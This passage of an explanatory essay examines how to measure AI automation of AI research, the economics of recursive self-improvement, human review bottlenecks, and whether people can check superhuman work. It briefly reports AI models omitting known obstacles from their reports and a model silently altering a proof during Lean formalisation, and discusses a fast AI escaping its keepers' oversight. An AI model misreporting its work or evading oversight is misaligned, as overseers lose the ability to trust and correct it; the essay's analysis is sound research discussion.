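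OpenAI defines its targets by what a system can do rather than by a percentage. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The main difference from the intern is therefore that people would no longer have to choose the questions.

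The intern still needed a good deal of help. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition, and the company says that more complex tasks need more human steering.

An intervention rate has several weaknesses as a measure of the human part:

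- It gives the same weight to supplying a missing password and to telling an agent that its whole approach is wrong.
- It leaves out the instruction that started the task, which may contain most of the thought.
- Researchers may never give an agent the tasks they expect it to fail.
- The rate falls if people stop checking, even if the agents have not improved.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and excluded the uncertain cases, so the result applies mainly to work with a clear outcome.

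By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent spends eight hours on an idea that a researcher then throws away, that still adds a full workday to the count.

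Companies also ask their staff how much AI increases their output. gentic.news, a site that covers AI, reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates are hard to trust. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated.

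Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, several of which would be harder to misjudge. A company could record how its researchers divide their time, how many researchers it employs, and what share of its R&D spending goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of wages. These measures are imperfect too. For example, the capital share rises when chips become more expensive, even if people do the same work as before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures.

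These measurements don't establish whether automation makes progress faster. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

### The "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in its safety document for the launch, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Sol fell below that level. Astra is the first model rated "High" in this category that OpenAI has released outside the company.

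The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High if its effect was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a high-performing mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", required fully automated AI research. OpenAI may have changed the wording before it rated Astra, but Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, similarly describes a High model as one that can speed up AI research and propose improvements by itself but still needs human supervision. By either description, a model can be rated High while people remain essential to the research.

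OpenAI used five tests, which the blog thezvi quotes from the system card:

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
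| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and predict examples it has not seen |

In every test, OpenAI chose the problem and knew how to score the answer. The tests cover writing code, running experiments and, in the debugging task, interpreting results. A model could do well on all five without being able to choose a worthwhile question or decide what a laboratory should train next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, thinks the tests don't give a great picture on their own but are good enough when combined with experience from using the model inside OpenAI. He calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump.

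The tests also measure only the model, although the threshold concerns its effect on researchers. A model that trains a small network twice as fast will not help much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips. To measure the effect directly, OpenAI would have to compare researchers who have the model with researchers who don't.

Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A supervisor who doesn't hear about an obstacle has no reason to step in, so the intervention rate could fall from one model to the next because the reports leave out more obstacles.

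### The removal test

The removal test is a more direct way to measure how much people contribute. It consists of two questions: how much would progress slow without the people, and how much would it slow without the AI? Both are needed because people and AI can each be indispensable to the same result.

Here is an example with invented numbers. People working alone need 100 days for a research project. They spend 20 days choosing the question, designing the experiment and interpreting the results, and 80 days writing and running the code. One project in four yields an improvement. Agents cut the 80 days to 8, so a mixed team needs 28 days per project. Agents working alone need only 8 days, but they choose questions so badly that only one project in fifty yields an improvement.

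| Who works | Days per project | Projects that succeed | Days per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI | 28 | 1 in 4 | 112 |
| People alone | 100 | 1 in 4 | 400 |
| AI alone | 8 | 1 in 50 | 400 |

Removing either the people or the AI slows progress by 72%. The two losses add up to 144%, so it makes no sense to say that AI does some percentage of the research and people do the rest. A company could truthfully report that its progress would collapse without AI, but that wouldn't mean it could manage without people.

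The result depends heavily on how well the agents choose projects. If one in fourteen of their projects succeeded, they would need 112 days per improvement, the same as the mixed team, and the people could leave without slowing progress. The agents would still choose much worse than people do, but they would make up for it by running three and a half times as many experiments as the mixed team. A laboratory with no spare chips could not run the extra experiments, so it would still benefit from people's judgement.

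The test has to specify how long the absence lasts. If everyone left a laboratory for a weekend, the agents would work through the experiments already set up, and the slowdown might be close to zero. Over a year, the agents would have to choose hundreds of new questions. Removing the AI instead would slow the work most at first, because researchers would struggle with code they had not written, and some of the slowdown would disappear as they learned it.

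The reason progress stops when people leave also matters. If company rules require a person to sign off on every release, releases stop at once, but that only shows that people are still in the oversight loop. The company can drop that rule far more quickly than it can build a machine with better judgement.

Laboratories sometimes lose access to some of their AI, by accident or by choice. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. This is weak evidence about the removal test, since OpenAI measured chip use, not discoveries. But it shows why removing one model isn't enough, because researchers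 switch to the next best one and the loss looks smaller than it would if they lost all AI.

### Two research projects without the researchers

The other half of the test is whether people have left the process, and the best available evidence on this is a small experiment that no AI company ran. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. Since the papers were not yet public, the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data used to train a model for tabular data.

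Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, further credit for renting chips, and full access to a computer and the internet. It could send its drafts to AI reviewers and start other agents to help.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and typeset complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the surrounding software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their own collaborators beforehand what they expected, and nine of the eleven who answered thought the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

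The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

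The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have started again with better data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the AI reviews could help train better research agents, because the reviewers seemed able to recognise poor work, but they admit that this is uncertain. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

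A rejection by NeurIPS standards is limited evidence that a paper is poor. When the conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. The graders of the machine-written papers also knew that a machine had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. But they were confident in their scores, and they mostly criticized basic reasoning rather than matters of taste. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

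Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, the main conference of a leading language-research association accepted a paper by a system called Zochi. People were involved only in preparing the manuscript and answering the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many such papers and report only the successes, so one acceptance is weak evidence of how often a system does good research.

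Anthropic's results on judgement are more favourable to AI. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next step that a model proposed in a research session with the step a person had chosen. The model's step was better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% in April 2026. These figures are self-reported, and they depend on which sessions Anthropic picked and who judged the steps. They also cover only single steps, whereas the agents in the two NeurIPS projects often took sensible single steps but failed to notice over several days that their overall approach was not working.

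Researchers still chose the questions and set the budgets for the two projects, and an agent that had to find its own question would have faced a harder task. Two projects are also a very small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer agents may do better. The largest uncertainty is how much of the progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from improving known scores step by step, which Kirgis and colleagues do not know. If most of it comes from improving scores, which agents already do well, losing its people would hurt a laboratory less than the two rejections suggest.

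## Calculating whether AI could improve itself without people

Even if the improvement loop could run without people, it would not necessarily speed up, because progress could slow as the remaining problems got harder.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term for each question. AI research is automatable when AI alone can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might still employ people to do it, for example because a regulator requires it. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Good inferred the second from the first, and economists have a standard way to calculate what is missing from that inference.

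### The growth condition

The usual starting point is a model of how research produces new technology, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

- A is the level of AI technology. Most writers measure it as algorithmic efficiency, so if a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, A has doubled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
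- R is the research input, meaning the amount of research work that people or machines are doing at the time.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra research input helps. If λ is 0.6, twice the input raises the speed by only 52%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 0.2, doubling A raises the speed by 15%. Here φ covers only this direct effect, not the whole feedback as in the earlier equation for hyperbolic growth.

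To keep growing by the same percentage every year, A has to rise twice as fast once it has doubled. A fixed human staff cannot achieve that with a φ of 0.2, so growth slows down. AI researchers change the calculation because better algorithms also enlarge the workforce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains the step: the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

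dA/dt = A^(λ + φ).

Growth outruns an exponential only if λ + φ is above 1. Take λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, which add up to 0.8. Each doubling of A then multiplies the speed by 1.74, which falls short of the doubling that steady growth requires. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.6 the sum is 1.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2.30. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, compounding continuously, the two cases develop as follows:

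| Year | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.2 | Exponential | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | undefined |

Machines do all the research in both cases, which differ only in how quickly new ideas get harder to find. That difference determines whether a 32-fold improvement in technology halves the growth rate or doubles it. Even in the slower case, technology is 32 times as good after five years, but its growth is slowing.

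One weakness of the model is that A measures efficiency, so explosive growth in A increases the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run without making any of them more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the result as a lower bound, because the machines could also work on raising their intelligence.

The second weakness is that the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit before any date, and the divergence in year 5 disappears. Suppose each generation squares the level of the one before, starting from 2, and each cycle takes six months. The level is 4 after six months, 16 after a year and 65,536 after two years. After five years it has 309 digits but is still finite. Growth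 faster than any exponential can therefore happen without a mathematical singularity, and the article treats this as the default outcome when feedback is strong enough.

### From exponents to things a company could measure

Nobody can look up λ and φ for AI research in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition with elasticities, which describe the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They break the improvement loop into three links:

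1. How much does algorithmic efficiency grow when research effort grows? They call this the return to research. In the standard model it equals λ/(1 − φ), which is 0.75 in the slower case above and 1.5 in the faster one.
2. How much does research effort rise when AI becomes more capable?
3. How much more capable does AI become when algorithmic efficiency rises?

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the three numbers multiply to more than 1. The standard model assumes that the second and third multiply to exactly 1, so in that model the first must be more than 1.

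Cunningham and colleagues quantify the links using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. For the third link, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Almost no direct evidence exists for the second link, so they calculated that each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

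Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude quadruples their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

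With these numbers, the three links multiply to about 0.6. A discovery that makes algorithms 10% more efficient would lead to another gain of about 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. So a loop too weak to sustain itself can still multiply every outside contribution by two and a half, and a company would notice that long before acceleration became self-sustaining.

The 9% is an average over a period when the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. They also describe how a crossing could be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each of which takes half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's share to zero, training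 would still need half the original computing power. The result is a growth spurt, which looks like self-sustaining acceleration until the other process takes up most of the computing power.

An acceleration could also be confined to AI research. AI is most likely to speed up work whose results are easy to check, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms. Those abilities could improve rapidly while abilities of wider economic value improved at their old pace. This would support a claim of an intelligence explosion in AI research, but not of an economic singularity.

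### Gain, delay and a hardening frontier

A related model counts improvements in the way epidemiologists count infections. An epidemic spreads if each patient infects more than one other person, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar reproduction number for AI research:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

The gain, a, is how much more productive research would become with slightly more capable AI if nothing delayed the results. Closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. Frontier hardness, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. With a gain of 3, a closure of 0.5 and a hardness of 2, the number is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the effect of each improvement fades. If closure rose to 0.9, the number would be 3 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 1.35, and improvements would amplify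 one another.

Delay is the time before an improvement makes later research more productive. It limits how fast improvements amplify one another, but doesn't affect whether they do. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. If that number is 2 and a cycle lasts six months, the effect can at most double every six months.

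Burtsev illustrates the model with five scenarios that differ only in the gain. The last column is the highest reproduction number that his formula gives for each:

| Scenario | Gain | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superhuman AI | Highest reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 | 0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 | 0.2 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
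| Temporary take-off | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 5.3 |

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev had no direct measurements of gain, closure or hardness, and he chose the first row so that human-level AI arrives in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. The pattern is more useful than the dates. In the smooth scenario, improvements never amplify one another, but feedback brings superhuman AI forward by 22 years. In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, the number rises just above 1 and drops back before machines reach human level, because the remaining progress has become too hard. Self-amplification therefore does not begin when AI reaches a certain level of intelligence.

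Closure can be high with people in the loop if they evaluate and integrate the machines' results efficiently, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system, as when agents produce complete papers that reviewers reject. In this model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a steep benchmark curve is poor evidence of self-amplification. Measurements inside one company can also miss self-amplification. Burtsev shows that several laboratories with reproduction numbers below 1 can be above 1 as a group if they learn enough from one another.

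### What a slow human step does to the total

Both models leave room for bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which AI could do 90 and people need 10 to choose the question, review the results and approve the next step. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9. People still need 10, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines could not make it more than 10 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

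The human step used to take a tenth of the project's time and now takes 92% of it. Doubling the machines' speed again would save less than half a day. Halving the time people take would save five days and make the project 17 times faster than it was originally. Removing people altogether would make it 100 times faster than it was originally. As machines get faster, a company gains more by cutting the human part, even if nobody there wants people out of the loop.

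A company can relieve the pressure without removing anyone, for instance by hiring more reviewers or having each handle several projects at once. Working in parallel finishes more projects but does not shorten any single one. This seriously limits how much it helps in the improvement loop, where each generation has to wait for the one before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this pressure at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

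The company reached its target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. Some of the increase would have happened anyway. By comparing developers' output before and after they started using AI, and with that of colleagues in the same months, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. They warn that the size is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to adopt the tools. The review process changed a great deal:

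| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Reviewers faced twice as many pull requests, and the typical one had also grown from 35 lines to 61. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month and approved the rest without any.

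Code quality did not visibly fall. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed stable, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to pass review. This could mean that people had been doing reviews the company did not need, or that the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. The company they studied was also unusually keen on AI tools, gave its staff unlimited access to them, and was building customer-support software, not AI models.

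Other companies are under the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between developers who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and those who want people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs AI agents that humans must not review code.

### Whether computing power is the limit

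Removing people would not give the full hundredfold gain if something else then held up the work, most likely a shortage of computing power. Researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

The dispute is about how far reasoning can replace experiments. Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. If every idea needs an experiment and the chips are already fully used, progress does not speed up. If better reasoning could replace experiments entirely, research effort might rise a thousandfold. In an intermediate case, where doubling labour raises research effort by 26%, it rises tenfold. Economists have tried to determine which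 case is closest to reality by studying how laboratories respond to changes in the prices of labour and computing power, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the results are inconclusive.

A second reason to expect a limit is that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. In one estimate, the rates are about 2.5 times a year and 1.5 times a year. Some discoveries apparently help only when a company trains on a larger scale. If most were like that, progress in algorithms would stall soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. But laboratories may have found such algorithms because they expected bigger budgets and looked for methods to suit them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had a reason to look for methods that didn't need more chips.

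The supply of chips is not fixed either. AI could help design better chips or build more factories, which Forethought treats as two feedback loops slower than the software loop. Revenue from better models also pays for more data centres. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of their calibration, partly because they take longer. Power stations and cooling systems take time to build, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Limited computing power could therefore slow an acceleration for years without preventing it.

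### Four readings of the evidence

Naam thinks the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it is only 1.7 times too weak, because each point on the index adds 9% to research effort and the loop needs 15%. The gap between the two estimates depends mostly on how much one believes the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, each point adds only 2 to 4%, and the loop is about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. A more cautious reading of the same kind of evidence can therefore easily give a result in the lower half of Naam's range.

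Anthropic reports a fourfold gain in output but has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Both figures could be accurate, because labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes to research in the same proportion, quadrupling it raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6.

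Epoch AI's index also shows no current acceleration. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ordinary inputs are enough to explain that rise. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues use, a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds 7 points, and the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds another 9 or 10. This is evidence against a strong acceleration before September 2026, but it cannot rule out a loop that was getting stronger while ideas were getting harder to find, because the two effects would offset each other.

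A September 2026 paper by 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, considers what could happen if AI research became fully automated. According to the summary on GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy AI systems, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, which would help build better successors. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese press account of the paper by 董, reports that if returns stayed similar after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

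That result depends on the return to research. The 22 authors cite historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research, a range that includes the faster case in the standard model. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, at which even a fully automated loop would grow only exponentially in that model. A difference of 0.2 in a number nobody has measured well can therefore separate steady growth from acceleration. The estimates also come from years when people did the research and the supply of computing power was growing quickly, so they may not apply to machines working with a fixed supply of chips. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, the authors say that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

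The tenfold figure doesn't contradict Naam or Epoch, because it applies to what could happen after full automation, while they describe the loop as it is now. A reader can accept that AI progress is not accelerating by itself in 2026 and still think it would if machines took over the last human tasks. Most of this evidence is against the claim that AI progress has already begun to accelerate by itself.

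### The measurement that would settle it

The calculation still lacks a number for the second link in the chain, which is how much more progress the same people make with the same chips when they get a more capable model. A company could measure this by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, then comparing how far each group reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the two models were ten points apart on Epoch's index, the teams with the better one would have to achieve about four times as much as the other teams to meet the 15% threshold. At 9% a point they would achieve 2.4 times as much, and if Naam is right, no more than about 1.3 times.

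The company would have to repeat the test with each generation, since a figure that rises from 5% to 9% to 13% is a very different warning from one that stays at 9%. It would also have to randomly vary how many chips each team gets. If better models helped only the teams with plenty of computing power, that would show that computing power is a real bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a version of this experiment and concede that it is expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

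Only the AI companies can run such a test, and outsiders lack even basic figures, such as how much of its research budget a laboratory spends on running AI researchers. According to InfoCom, the 22 authors want governments to make companies report how fast they are progressing, how much of their research is automated and how they divide their research spending. Those reports would help estimate the return to research, but measuring the effect of a better model on the same team would still require the experiment.

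## Judging whether people can check work beyond their ability

People who no longer do the research could still check it. Their checks are useful only if they can react before a fast machine has finished and can tell good work from bad when the machine is better at the research than they are.

### The argument from speed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that people could lose control of a machine no more intelligent than themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he explained that they might act too slowly to stop it, just as a driver who notices a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work.

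People also need information to react in time. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his body. In another example, a bottle factory runs on instructions to produce as much as possible. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

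Wiener's best evidence was an IBM program for draughts (checkers) that learned from the games it played. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in 1960, arguing that a machine has no will and, apart from malfunctions, can produce only what follows from the instructions and data people put into it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He also called *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which Wiener wrote before his 1960 article, "level-headed" and contrasted its calm view of computers with Wiener's later warnings.

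Samuel's reply works against the fear that machines will rebel, but Wiener's argument does not depend on rebellion. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel could rightly answer that the owner should have told it to stop at a certain stock level, but instructions given in advance can replace a fast reaction only for dangers that somebody foresaw.

The difference in speed is far greater for the prisoner in Vinge's essay, who thinks a million times faster than his keepers. During a one-hour meeting of its keepers, such a mind would have about 114 years to think. Nobody could follow its reasoning as it happened or step in between its actions. If the machine were free to act, a person on the loop, who watches and can intervene, would offer almost no protection.

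A person in the loop, who approves each step, is in a different position, because the machine's owners can make it wait. A bank's computer can process a payment in milliseconds, yet it will hold a large one over the weekend until a manager signs. The 114 years also pass only if the chips keep running during the meeting. Vinge's prisoner has years to plot because his masters leave him awake between messages, but the owners of a computer can stop it after every answer. Pausing would give up most of the advantage of a fast machine, and a company with competitors has a reason not to do it, but the machine's speed alone does not make pausing impossible.

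Waiting does not reduce the amount of work to check. Suppose a reviewer needs one eight-hour day to check what the fast mind does in a year of its own time. If the machine keeps working during those eight hours, it produces about 900 more years of results. The company then has to either leave nearly all of those results unused or use them without review.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

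The number 8,633 is the product of two prime numbers. A person looking for them by hand might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the 24th prime, 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. For larger numbers, the difference in effort can be enormous. Many other problems are also easier to check than to solve.

How much easier an answer is to check than to find depends on what it claims. Anyone with a map can check that a delivery route through thirty towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. But checking that no shorter route exists may mean repeating much of the search.

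Formal proofs are the best case for a human reviewer because a proof checker can do nearly all the work. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Each step in the proof follows from a definition or an earlier step by a permitted rule. Checking a step takes no insight, and a thousand-page proof just has more steps to check.

OpenAI used this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. On average, each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI included versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language with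 a built-in proof checker. These cover about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The other results depend on human readers, and errors began to appear at once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts and said that its own audit had found the problems. But Infobae relays a *Scientific American* report that credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. An unchecked mistake could spread much further in an improvement loop, where each result feeds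 into the next.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders have little idea how often the model writes a confident but wrong proof.

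An expert who needed one week for each manuscript would take almost 14 years to check them all, working every week of the year. Some are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

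### Proving the right statement

A valid Lean proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but somebody has to check that it is the statement they wanted. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it in almost three centuries. If the formal version leaves out the condition that the two numbers are prime, a checker will accept a one-line proof of the trivial claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers, which does nothing to settle the conjecture.

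Real mistakes would be harder to see, because the statement of a modern theorem rests on many definitions, and an error in any of them changes the theorem's meaning. Mathematicians still have far less to check than before, because they can read a statement and its definitions without following the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal check also cannot show whether a result is new or the question was important.

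The formal proof may differ from the written one, too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument the user wanted to check is still wrong.

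They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they do not. One bound claimed in the written paper requires a function to have four extra derivatives, a measure of how smooth it is. The corresponding Lean proof requires five, so it establishes a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean version gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

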